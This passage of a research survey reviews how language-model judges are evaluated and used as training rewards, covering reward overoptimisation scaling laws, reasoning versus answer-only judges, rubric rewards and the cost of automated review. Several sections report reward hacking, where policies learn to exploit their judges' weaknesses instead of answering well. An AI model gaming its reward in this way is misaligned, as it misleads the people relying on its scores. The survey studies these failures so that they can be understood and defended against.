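In a follow-up, *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that models can sometimes recognise a fact that they cannot recall. They trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease. All the models learned to tell the right answer from a wrong one before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they forgot how to produce the answer sooner than how to recognise it, and the larger models kept more of the ability to recognise it.

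GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on real events from 2002 to 2024. The researchers asked about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, which receive progressively less coverage. The models could neither recall nor recognise facts with very little coverage, could recognise but not recall those with more, and could do both for those with the most. Checking was therefore easier than recalling only for facts with intermediate coverage.

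These results don't necessarily conflict with Song and colleagues' near-zero gaps on trivia, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers that models had to reject, while Song and colleagues' models had to reject their own. A model that answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia may reject "Perth" but will probably accept "Sydney".

Davidson and colleagues also changed some of the invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. When asked, the models then gave only the new answer, but they accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A judge like this would accept an outdated answer that it would never give itself, so testing how well a judge answers questions does not reveal every error it will make when judging.

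### Judges that cannot answer the question

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) examined how a judge's ability to answer a question affects its marking. They had people label 1,200 model responses to 160 questions as correct, incorrect or "not sure". The questions came from MT-Bench and a new set on business and finance. One question asks for the yields of two bonds, and another how two accounting standards treat losses on debt.

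Judges agreed with the human labels much less often on questions they could not answer correctly themselves. Their overall agreement did not show this weakness because it also included questions they could answer. A test set that is easy for the judge will therefore overstate its reliability on harder questions. To assess a model about as strong as a leading judge, a developer most needs the questions that the judge cannot answer correctly.

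Giving the judge a correct answer written by an expert largely solved the problem. In one comparison, the quality of this reference mattered more than the size of the judge. Qwen2.5 7B with good human references agreed with the human labels more closely than GPT-4o did with references written by a model. With a reliable reference, the judge only has to decide whether two answers are equivalent, instead of solving the question itself.

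References also make better use of experts' time than labels do. Experts would have to read 8,000 answers to label the responses of 50 models to 160 questions, but they could write 160 references and use them for every model. References can also make the judge more accurate than the model it assesses, in which case Dorner and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply. They work only if an expert can write a correct answer and the judge can recognise correct answers that look different from it. For example, a valid proof may share no steps with the reference.

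### Labelling proofs with extra computation

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to find faults in mathematical proofs without a reference solution. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Experts gave each proof in a sample a score of 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The judge listed any faults it found and scored the proof, and its reward was higher the closer its score was to the experts'.

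A judge could exploit this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The researchers therefore trained a second judge, a "meta-verifier", to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. After they added this check to the reward, the average quality of the first judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier itself produced these quality figures, so they are not an independent measure of the improvement.

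The researchers then used the judge to train a model that writes proofs. As that model improved, its errors became harder to find and labelling them took experts longer. Shao and colleagues eventually replaced the experts with an automatic procedure:

1. The judge analyses each proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the model checks that analysis several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
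3. If enough valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score.
4. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the proof receives a 1. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

Rejecting a proof over a single confirmed fault can work where a majority vote fails. Suppose each independent analysis has a 20% chance of finding a particular fault. The analyses that missed it would usually win a majority vote. But if one confirmed finding is enough to reject the proof, eight analyses will miss the fault only 17% of the time, and 64 will miss it less than once in a million. Extra analyses do not help if the judge cannot detect that kind of fault.

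The automatic labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say the labels were consistent with expert judgment in quality checks, but they give no error rate. Discarding unclear proofs probably removed some of the hardest cases.

The finished system provides stronger evidence, because experts graded its best proofs. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. For these contests, it wrote and refined many proofs for each problem and checked each proof 64 times. The problems it solved fully had proofs that passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually found real faults in its own proofs.

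These results show that a judge can help train a model of similar ability when careful reading can reveal a proof's faults. The judge may still have blind spots that these results missed, because the contests had only 24 problems and the experts graded only the proofs that the system rated highest. The method also depended on experts at the start, and checking whether the automatic labels remain accurate requires more expert labels.

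### A test for replacing human raters

Developers who want to use a judge instead of people need a way to decide whether it is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that takes at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one rater, and compare that rater's verdict and the judge's verdict on each item with those of the remaining raters.
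2. Calculate how often the judge matches the others at least as well as the omitted rater does, and how often the omitted rater matches them at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a statistical correction for running several tests.
5. Accept the judge if it passes against at least half the raters.

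The allowance reflects the lower cost of using a judge. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost the most. A judge can therefore pass even if it is worse than the people it replaces. Suppose that on 100 items the judge matches the other raters better on 15, an expert does so on 22, and they tie on 63. Counting ties for both, the judge does at least as well as the expert on 78% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 85%. The seven-point deficit is significantly smaller than the 20-point allowance, so the judge wins this comparison.

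Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed on eight of them, but none passed on MT-Bench or SummEval. Two models passed on SummEval when the prompt included four examples. Price and presumed size were poor predictors of which models passed. On images of skin lesions, GPT-4o-mini passed and GPT-4o failed, while Gemini 1.5 Pro passed and the cheaper Flash failed.

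The failures on MT-Bench contrast with Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. But failing the test does not show that a judge is worse than human raters. The MT-Bench sample had only about two raters per item and 82 items per rater. When raters often disagree, it is hard to tell whether the judge or the omitted rater better matches the others.

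The test needs a few raters who each assess many items. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) follows this design, with three graduate students and just over 70 items in each of two sets. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) instead had 288 raters assess ten pairs each, which was too few for a useful test of any one rater. It reported only how often the judge matched the others at least as well as the omitted rater did, averaged over all raters. This figure can look impressive because ties count in the judge's favour. If two people agree on 70% of two-way choices, a judge that tosses a coin will match one of them at least as well as the other does on 65% of items.

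The results of even a well-designed test apply only to the kinds of outputs and raters it sampled, and a sample of fifty to a hundred items will rarely include an uncommon failure. No comparison with human labels, including this test, can identify a judge that is more accurate than people. Calderon and colleagues prove that when judges choose between categories, the ideal judge under their test always gives the raters' majority verdict, even when that verdict is wrong.

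## Training experiments with the judge as reward

The answers in a test set are fixed, but during training they change in response to the judge's verdicts. The policy produces more of whatever the judge rewards, so if the judge overrates some feature, the policy will use that feature more and more. The judge then has to assess answers unlike those used to measure its accuracy.

Suppose judge A picks the worse of two stories in a random 20% of pairs. Judge B does so in only 5% of pairs, but always because the worse story opens with a dramatic stock sentence. B is the better evaluator but may be worse as a reward. A's errors push the policy in many directions and mostly slow its learning, while B's errors all favor the stock opening. After enough training, nearly every story will open that way, even though B is still 95% accurate on the original pairs.

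Wen and colleagues found that human raters have the same weakness. For scaling, it matters whether larger judges allow more training before the policy starts to get worse.

### How true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can be optimised against an imperfect reward before its quality declines. Measuring this with people would have taken a very large number of labels, so they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter scalar reward model. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each small model while tracking the gold model's score, which served as the true reward.

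They described how far the policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For answers written by the trained policy, this is the average logarithm of how many times more likely the trained policy is to write them than the starting model. Distance, d, is the square root of the KL divergence. The true reward followed one formula when the reward model picked the best of n answers, and another under reinforcement learning:

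best of n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the gain turns into a loss. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Under reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at a distance of d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β × d. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is 1.36 at a distance of 2.7. If β falls to 0.4, the peak rises by about a third, to 1.79 at a distance of 4.5.

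In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. Larger reward models therefore allowed more training before the decline began, and a higher peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to train on, however, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues give two reasons why true reward falls short of measured reward. The first is random error. If measured reward is true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the two have equal variance, each extra point of measured reward brings half a point of true reward on average. This error alone would make training inefficient, but true reward would keep rising. They think true reward declines mostly for the second reason, which is that the policy starts producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example,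 if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. They interpret the fall in β as a sign that larger reward models handle unfamiliar answers better.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. The researchers compared only these two sizes, and they warn that more capable policies might manipulate a reward model in ways that make the formulas fail.

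The reinforcement learning formula has since fit results in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies it to methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve when quality was measured by GPT-4's preferences.

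Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

largest possible gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

Here M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence. Raising K helps only until it reaches about log M, beyond which the data cannot support more optimisation. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

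This limits how much cheap labels can help. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8, which increases the possible gain by only about 22%. The theory assumes that the labels reflect the true reward apart from random noise, so it does not cover a judge with a consistent bias.

### Policies trained on AI and human labels

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind this kind of training, raises two questions about replacing human labels with AI labels: how well the AI's preferences match people's, and how its bias affects the policy. Agreement figures address only the first. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, studied the second by training policies on each kind of label and asking people to compare the outputs.

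The judge was PaLM 2 Large, then the largest model in Google's PaLM 2 family, and the policy was Extra-Small, the smallest. The judge read each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers averaged its preferences. They trained one reward model on these averaged preferences and another on human labels from existing datasets, then used each to train a policy. The baseline was the same Extra-Small model before reinforcement learning.

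| Human evaluation | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, preferred to the baseline | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue, preferred to the baseline | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue, rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

Neither of the first two differences was statistically significant. In direct comparisons, people preferred the policy trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Both trained policies wrote longer answers than the baseline, which may have swayed the evaluators, but both still beat the baseline after a correction for length.

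The AI labels' clear win on harmlessness has some caveats. Evaluators rated each reply only as harmless or harmful, so a policy could do well by being unhelpfully cautious. The human labels came from earlier OpenAI and Anthropic projects, whose raters may have applied different standards from the people who evaluated the policies. Mistakes the evaluators overlooked would not have counted against either policy. Even so, the results are direct evidence that AI labels can train a policy people like as much as one trained on human labels, at least for short summaries and ordinary dialogue.

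Lee and colleagues also tried the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge, even though larger judges matched human preferences between summaries more often. People still preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the large model was the judge.

How the researchers used the small judge mattered more. A reward model learns from the starting policy's answers, so it becomes "stale" as the policy changes. When the small judge instead scored each new summary directly, people preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, and to those of the policy trained through a reward model 60% of the time. Direct scoring avoids the staleness, but the policy can still exploit faults in the judge.

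### Reasoning and answer-only judges in creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested directly whether the more accurate judge trains the better policy. They chose creative writing, where no program can check an answer, and built every judge and policy from the Qwen3 family. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the story that got more votes as the better one. This reference judge, again called "Gold", gives a verdict without written reasoning. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.
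2. Gold labelled about 21,800 other story pairs, which the researchers used to train smaller judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. At each size, one judge learned to answer at once by imitating Gold's verdicts, and another learned to reason first through reinforcement learning.
3. Each small judge then trained a policy of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The policy wrote two new stories per prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the policy learned from the preferred story. Pairs with contradictory verdicts dropped out.
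4. Every ten steps, Gold compared stories from the policies, and the researchers turned its verdicts into Elo ratings. In this system, borrowed from chess, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 means winning about 91%.

On the fixed pairs, the reasoning judges agreed with Gold more often than the answer-only judges at every size. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's agreement from 60.0% to 83.2%, while the same model reached only 64.7% by imitating a larger model's written reasoning.

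The answer-only judges usually worked better as rewards. The table shows how far ahead the policy trained with them was at its best point, as rated by Gold.

| Policy | Judge | Lead with the answer-only judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
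| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge won in seven of the eight settings, five of them by a statistically clear margin. The average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Answer-only policies also lost fewer points between their peak and the end of training, an average of 60 compared with 130 for the others.

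The intervals reflect only the stored comparisons, not the variation between repeated training runs. Individual ratings also varied considerably. In one run with an untrained reasoning judge, the policy's rating rose by 128 points in ten steps. A policy's peak rating therefore depends partly on luck. Averaging each run's five best ratings reduces this problem, and answer-only judges still came out ahead in the same seven settings, by 107 points on average.

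One run shows the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues described. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge used to train it rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from Gold fell from 803 to 501. That drop implies that Gold would prefer the earlier version's stories in about 85% of comparisons.

### Why the more accurate judge can teach less

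A more accurate version of the same judge did not always train a better policy. Raychev and colleagues saved the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at intervals during its training and used the saved versions to train policies. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 61.5%, 64.5%, 68.7%, 71.5%, 79.2% and finally 82.3%. The version at 79.2% trained a better policy than the version at 82.3%. They report no repeat runs, so chance could explain this reversal, but the last few points of accuracy brought no visible benefit.

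One explanation is that, in DPO, the effect of a mislabeled pair on the policy's update depends on which two stories are in the pair. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore push the policy in different directions. The judges also discard different pairs for contradictory verdicts, so their policies learn from different examples. A static accuracy score measures neither effect, and it is based on stories written by people rather than those the policy is currently writing.

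A second possibility is that the reasoning judges, which were rewarded for the right verdict whatever their reasoning, learned arguments that happen to work for Reddit stories but fail on a policy's later output. Raychev and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because they did not measure how accurate the judges remained during training.

### Larger judges than the policy

Judge size made a substantial difference in the same experiments. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best rating was 1,488 using an answer-only judge of the same size, 1,549 using an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 using a 14-billion-parameter judge. Results with reasoning judges also improved with size, but less regularly, and the 8-billion judge led to a slightly higher rating (1,507) than the 14-billion one (1,451).

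The researchers summarised all 16 runs with a fitted formula. Each doubling of the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 Elo points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. Policies with those advantages would win about 69% and 66% of comparisons judged by Gold. Each doubling of the policy's size was associated with gains of 176 points with answer-only judges and 119 with reasoning judges. The formula explains about 95% of the variation, but it has six adjustable parameters fitted to 16 results, and the researchers describe it as a summary of those runs, not a way to predict new ones.

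Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion policy reached a higher peak than the 4-billion policy but peaked earlier, at around step 130 compared with around step 320. The larger policy may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, policies of two sizes peaked at the same distance from the initial policy. But training steps and distance are different measures, and a larger policy may move further per step.

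### What Gold's ratings leave open

Gold rated all the policies' stories, and no person read them. Gold learned to predict Reddit votes on stories by people and may be unreliable on anything else. It is also an answer-only Qwen3 model, like the answer-only judges, which may have won partly because they resemble it.

Raychev and colleagues checked the result with a second judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It compared the best stories from answer-only and reasoning runs for a 4-billion-parameter policy. It preferred the answer-only story for 17 of 40 prompts in the runs with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 in the runs with 14-billion-parameter judges, or 42 of 80 overall. They call this inconclusive.

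The check casts more doubt on the size of the effect than that word suggests. Gold's leads of 135 and 269 points imply that answer-only stories should have won about 27 and 33 comparisons, or 60 of the 80 in total (75%). The 95% interval for the second judge's result is well below that, at 42% to 63%. Answer-only judges may still have trained slightly better policies, but most of the advantage seems to depend on Gold's preferences.

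The stories also became repetitive. When both policy and judge had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories the answer-only policy wrote at its peak had the same opening line. A person who read twenty of them would notice at once, but a judge that compares two stories at a time can't penalise the repetition because its input doesn't include the others.

Finally, the answer-only judges were trained by imitation and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning, so either the training method or the reasoning could have caused the reversal. The experiment also covered only one model family and one kind of writing.

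### When reasoning judges did better

A similar experiment five to seven months earlier gave the opposite result. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen3 judges to imitate a larger reference, but their reference was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The prompts were general requests, and the judges scored one answer at a time from 0 to 9.

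Static accuracy again failed to predict how the policies would turn out. Once trained, reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the reference almost equally well, but the policies trained with them were very different. With non-reasoning judges of up to 14 billion parameters, the policy earned ever higher rewards from its judge while its score from the reference began to fall. A policy trained with a reasoning judge of only 4 billion parameters scored highly with both its judge and the reference.

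The reasoning judges' advantage depended on first imitating the reference's written reasoning. Judges that skipped this stage and learned only from the reference's scores did not train comparable policies. Longer reasoning also helped. Giving a non-reasoning judge a rubric written by the reference did not adequately substitute for reasoning.

However, when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the successful policies had learned to exploit weaknesses in the judges rather than give good answers. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public test judged by GPT-4.1, which placed it above much stronger models. GPT-4.1 was not used in the training, so the weakness was not limited to one judge. The policies learned this even though the researchers had added a rule to the judges' instructions against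 outputs designed to win high scores.

In both experiments, the judges that worked in the same way as the reference did better. Answer-only judges won when the reference was Gold, which answers without reasoning first, and judges that had copied the reference's reasoning won when it was the OpenAI model, which reasons first. The results may therefore reflect how closely a judge imitates its reference more than whether reasoning makes a better reward, although the studies' different tasks and training methods could also explain them. Neither study can settle the question without human readers, because a strong reference judge can be very wrong about the policy it is rating, as Liu and colleagues' results show.

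### Rubric rewards with a small judge

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book with the same main title as the 2026 review, describes how AI feedback was first used to replace preference labels and now also supplies rubric rewards for tasks without checkable answers. A rubric can do part of the judge's work, which changes how much the judge's size matters.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, had one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model both answer questions and write the rubrics for marking them. A separate, smaller judge applied the rubrics and did not change during training. The process alternated between two phases of 50 steps:

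1. The model answers questions, the judge marks the answers against the rubrics, and the model learns to earn higher marks.
2. The model writes new rubrics. A rubric earns more reward the further it separates the judge's mark for one of the model's recent answers from its mark for an older answer to the same question.

The second phase needs no human labels because it assumes that recent answers are better than earlier ones. If the policy has started to exploit the judge, that assumption fails, and the new rubrics will favour the exploit.

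The researchers then varied the judge's size. They measured the judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench using the trained rubrics, and tested the policy on twelve benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | Policy, average of twelve tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 22.1 | 34.0 | 67.9 |
| 1.7B | 46.0 | 43.4 | 69.3 |
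| 4B | 61.6 | 55.1 | 66.5 |
| 8B | 59.5 | 58.0 | 67.1 |
| 14B | 67.6 | 62.3 | 69.0 |
| 32B | 66.5 | 61.4 | 67.7 |

JudgeBench accuracy nearly doubled from the smallest judge to the one with 14 billion parameters, but training with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge produced the best policy. Li, Xin and colleagues suggest that larger judges may tolerate vague criteria, in which case training would do less to push the model toward writing precise ones.

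The differences in policy scores may not be due to judge size. The scores span only 2.8 points and show no clear trend with judge size. Other choices, such as how often to alternate the phases or how to reward the rubrics, changed the average by 1.4 to 2.6 points. Two programming tests account for about 70% of the gap between the policies trained with the 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter judges, while school mathematics scores were 95.7% to 95.9% with every judge. It is safer to conclude that judge size made no consistent difference than that a small judge is better.

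This may be because the trained rubrics can include the correct answer. For a question about the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the trained rubric gave 80% of the marks for the correct area of 144, so the judge could award most of the marks by looking for that number. Krumdick and colleagues found the same benefit when they gave small judges a correct answer written by an expert. In EvoLM, however, the answer comes from the 8-billion-parameter model and can be wrong.

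Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model, scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, far above any of the judges with rubrics, but the policy it trained averaged only 59.7%. The policy scored especially low in programming and on logic puzzles. Li, Xin and colleagues consider these results consistent with overoptimisation. A model can therefore score well on a benchmark and still be a poor reward, but this comparison does not show exactly why, because Skywork-Reward-V2 is a different kind of model from the rubric judges and was trained differently.

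### Why the studies disagree about judge size

The first difference between the creative-writing experiments and EvoLM is the judge's task. Raychev and colleagues' judges had to decide for themselves which story was better, and a larger model has more knowledge to use in that decision. In EvoLM, the judge followed criteria that a model of fixed size had written, so replacing a 1.7-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion-parameter one did not change the main source of knowledge about the task.

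The experiments also differ in how they scored the policies. Gao and Raychev both trained small judges to imitate a reference, then used the same reference to score the policies. A larger judge can imitate the reference more closely, including its faults, so the policy trained with that judge will score higher whether or not the reference is right. EvoLM used a more independent standard: twelve benchmarks that its judges were not trained to imitate, most of which have checkable answers. On these benchmarks, larger judges no longer produced better policies, although the policy may need little help from a judge on such problems.

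Of these experiments, only the one by Lee and colleagues had people assess policies trained with judges of different sizes. In that experiment, replacing the smallest judge with the largest helped less than having the smallest judge score summaries directly.

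## Deployed systems: cost, volume and errors at scale

Judge models can evaluate far more text than people can, at a small fraction of the cost. However, the number of wrong verdicts grows with the volume, and no additional people are available to find them.

### How much there is to check

According to figures from Alphabet, Google's parent company, outside developers were processing 7 billion tokens a minute through its Gemini models in October 2025 (Expansión, *Alphabet supera los 100,000 mdd en un solo trimestre por primera vez*, 2025). A year later they were processing 32 billion, and the Gemini app had grown from 650 million users to a billion (ETV Bharat, *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ*, 2026). Google's AI products together process over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month (PC Gamer, *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*).

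An English token is about three quarters of a word, and people read roughly 250 words a minute. Reading 32 billion tokens a minute would therefore take about 96 million people working round the clock. Raters would actually have less to read, because the count includes prompts as well as answers, and a model reprocesses the earlier conversation with each new message. Even so, people could read only a tiny sample.

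Software has grown in a similar way. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the code-hosting site GitHub was processing 275 million commits (saved sets of changes) a week by mid-2026. Inside Anthropic, human code review had become the constraint on further speed. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, which gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process:

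overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the accelerated part, and s is how many times faster that part has become. If writing code took 70% of the time and review took 30%, writing code ten times faster makes the whole process only 2.7 times faster. Even if writing code were instant, the whole process would be only 3.3 times faster.

A small team can now produce more code than one colleague can easily review. OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes three engineers who used the company's coding agent, Codex, to open and merge about 1,500 pull requests in five months. A colleague normally reviews each of these proposed code changes before it takes effect. At the reported average of 3.5 per engineer per day, a reviewer who spent 45 minutes on each would need the full working day to keep up with all three engineers.

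### Code review at one company

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how this growth affected human review. They followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits on use, and by the end of the study period it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

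| | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Together, these figures imply that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many. The second increase is little more than the growth in the number of reviewers. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the original volume to 32% of a volume three times as large.

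AI review kept pace with the volume of pull requests, but whether it maintained quality is much less clear. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. He et al. could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones, although developers followed their AI-written changes with bug fixes no more often than with new features. The share of reversals is also a weak measure of quality when people read less of the code, because they may take longer to notice faults. The researchers had no data on incidents or maintainability.

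The company was also unusually favourable to AI, and the study does not compare the AI reviewers' findings with what human reviewers would have found in the same code. The study shows that a company can replace much of its human review without an obvious early failure.

### What a million verdicts cost

The table gives the cost of a million verdicts, assuming the judge reads 2,000 tokens for each. The first four prices are from Norman and colleagues, as of April 2026. The next two, from Rao and Callison-Burch, are autumn 2026 prices for decision models, which write no text. The last row uses the cost per query from the Rwandan study of health answers, in which physicians were the human raters.

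| Judge or rater | Price | A million verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 per million tokens | $10,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 per million tokens | $5,000 |
| Qwen 3 8B | $0.20 per million tokens | $400 |
| GPT-oss 120B | $0.15 per million tokens | $300 |
| Jev | $0.042 per million tokens | $84 |
| Perplexity's Decider | $0.02 per million tokens | $40 |
| Physicians in Rwanda | $9.17 per query | $9.17 million |

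The physicians marked each answer on 11 criteria, so their price covers 11 marks. Even at an eleventh of that price, a million marks would cost over $800,000, about 80 times as much as the most expensive judge. Human checks can therefore make up most of an automated system's budget. Having physicians check 1% of a million verdicts at the full price would cost about $92,000, nine times the bill for Claude Opus 4.6.

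At these prices, few companies need to use a weak judge for short texts. On JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6's raw agreement with the correct answers was 95.6%, compared with 85.4% for GPT-oss 120B. Over a million comparisons of similar difficulty, Opus would make about 102,000 fewer errors for an extra $9,700, or roughly ten cents per error avoided. That calculation excludes the judges' output, which can cost more than their input.

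Rao and Callison-Burch recorded full bills for 5,003 verdicts, mostly on short texts. Jev's bill was 6.3 cents, or about $13 per million verdicts. This is well below the $84 in the table because Jev reads a text once for all its criteria, so it used only about 300 tokens per verdict. The next table gives the judge models' bills per million verdicts.

| Setting | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
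| Fast judge, whole rubric at once | $200 | $2,300 | $680 |
| Fast judge, one criterion at a time | $370 | $4,100 | $830 |
| The same, with high reasoning effort | $450 | $8,500 | $1,200 |
| Higher-priced judge, one criterion at a time | $2,900 | $12,000 | $840 |

In the first two settings, the judge models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models and took 5 to 350 times as long. Among the fast judges, Google's cost about 11 times as much as OpenAI's. The choice of model can therefore affect cost more than the choice between low and high effort.

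Jev returned all its verdicts in 29 seconds, while the fast judges took between 859 and 6,298 seconds when judging one criterion at a time. At the same rates, a million verdicts would take Jev about an hour and a half and the others between two days and two weeks. Users can shorten this by sending more requests at once, up to the provider's limit. Perplexity's limit for the Decider was ten requests a second, which allows a million requests in about 28 hours.

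### Reasoning and long transcripts

Providers usually charge more for tokens that a model writes than for tokens it reads. Suppose a judge model costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Reading 2,000 tokens for each of a million verdicts costs $10,000. Writing 500 tokens of reasoning per verdict adds $12,500, which more than doubles the total, and writing 5,000 tokens instead adds $125,000.

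Judging the work of an agent, a model that carries out a long task in many steps, can cost far more. OpenAI describes one Codex run that took seven hours and more than 200 turns to produce a change of about 500 lines, and another that took about 12 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. This doesn't measure the length of the transcript, but longer tasks will usually leave more for a judge to read.

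If an agent takes 200 turns and each adds 2,500 tokens, the transcript is 500,000 tokens long. Reading it once at $5 per million tokens costs $2.50, compared with one cent for a 2,000-token answer, and reading a million such transcripts would cost $2.5 million. A person would need about 25 hours to read one, so the judge is still much cheaper. Either the judge or the person could save most of the effort by reading only the final 500 lines, but would then miss anything harmful that the agent did and left out of the result.

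A large provider cannot afford to have its best judges read everything. At list prices, one pass over Google's 3.2 quadrillion monthly tokens would cost $64 million with the Decider, $640 million with Qwen 3 8B and $16 billion with Claude Opus 4.6. A year of Opus would cost $192 billion, slightly more than PC Gamer's figure of $180–190 billion for Google's expected capital expenditure. Google would not pay list prices for its own models, and repeated text inflates the token count. But a provider on this scale would probably still have to use a cheap judge for most outputs and the strongest for only a sample.

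### An automated code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI trained to find faults in pull requests. In October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, as well as every pull request inside OpenAI. If people spent 15 minutes on each, the external ones alone would take over 3,000 reviewers working eight-hour days.

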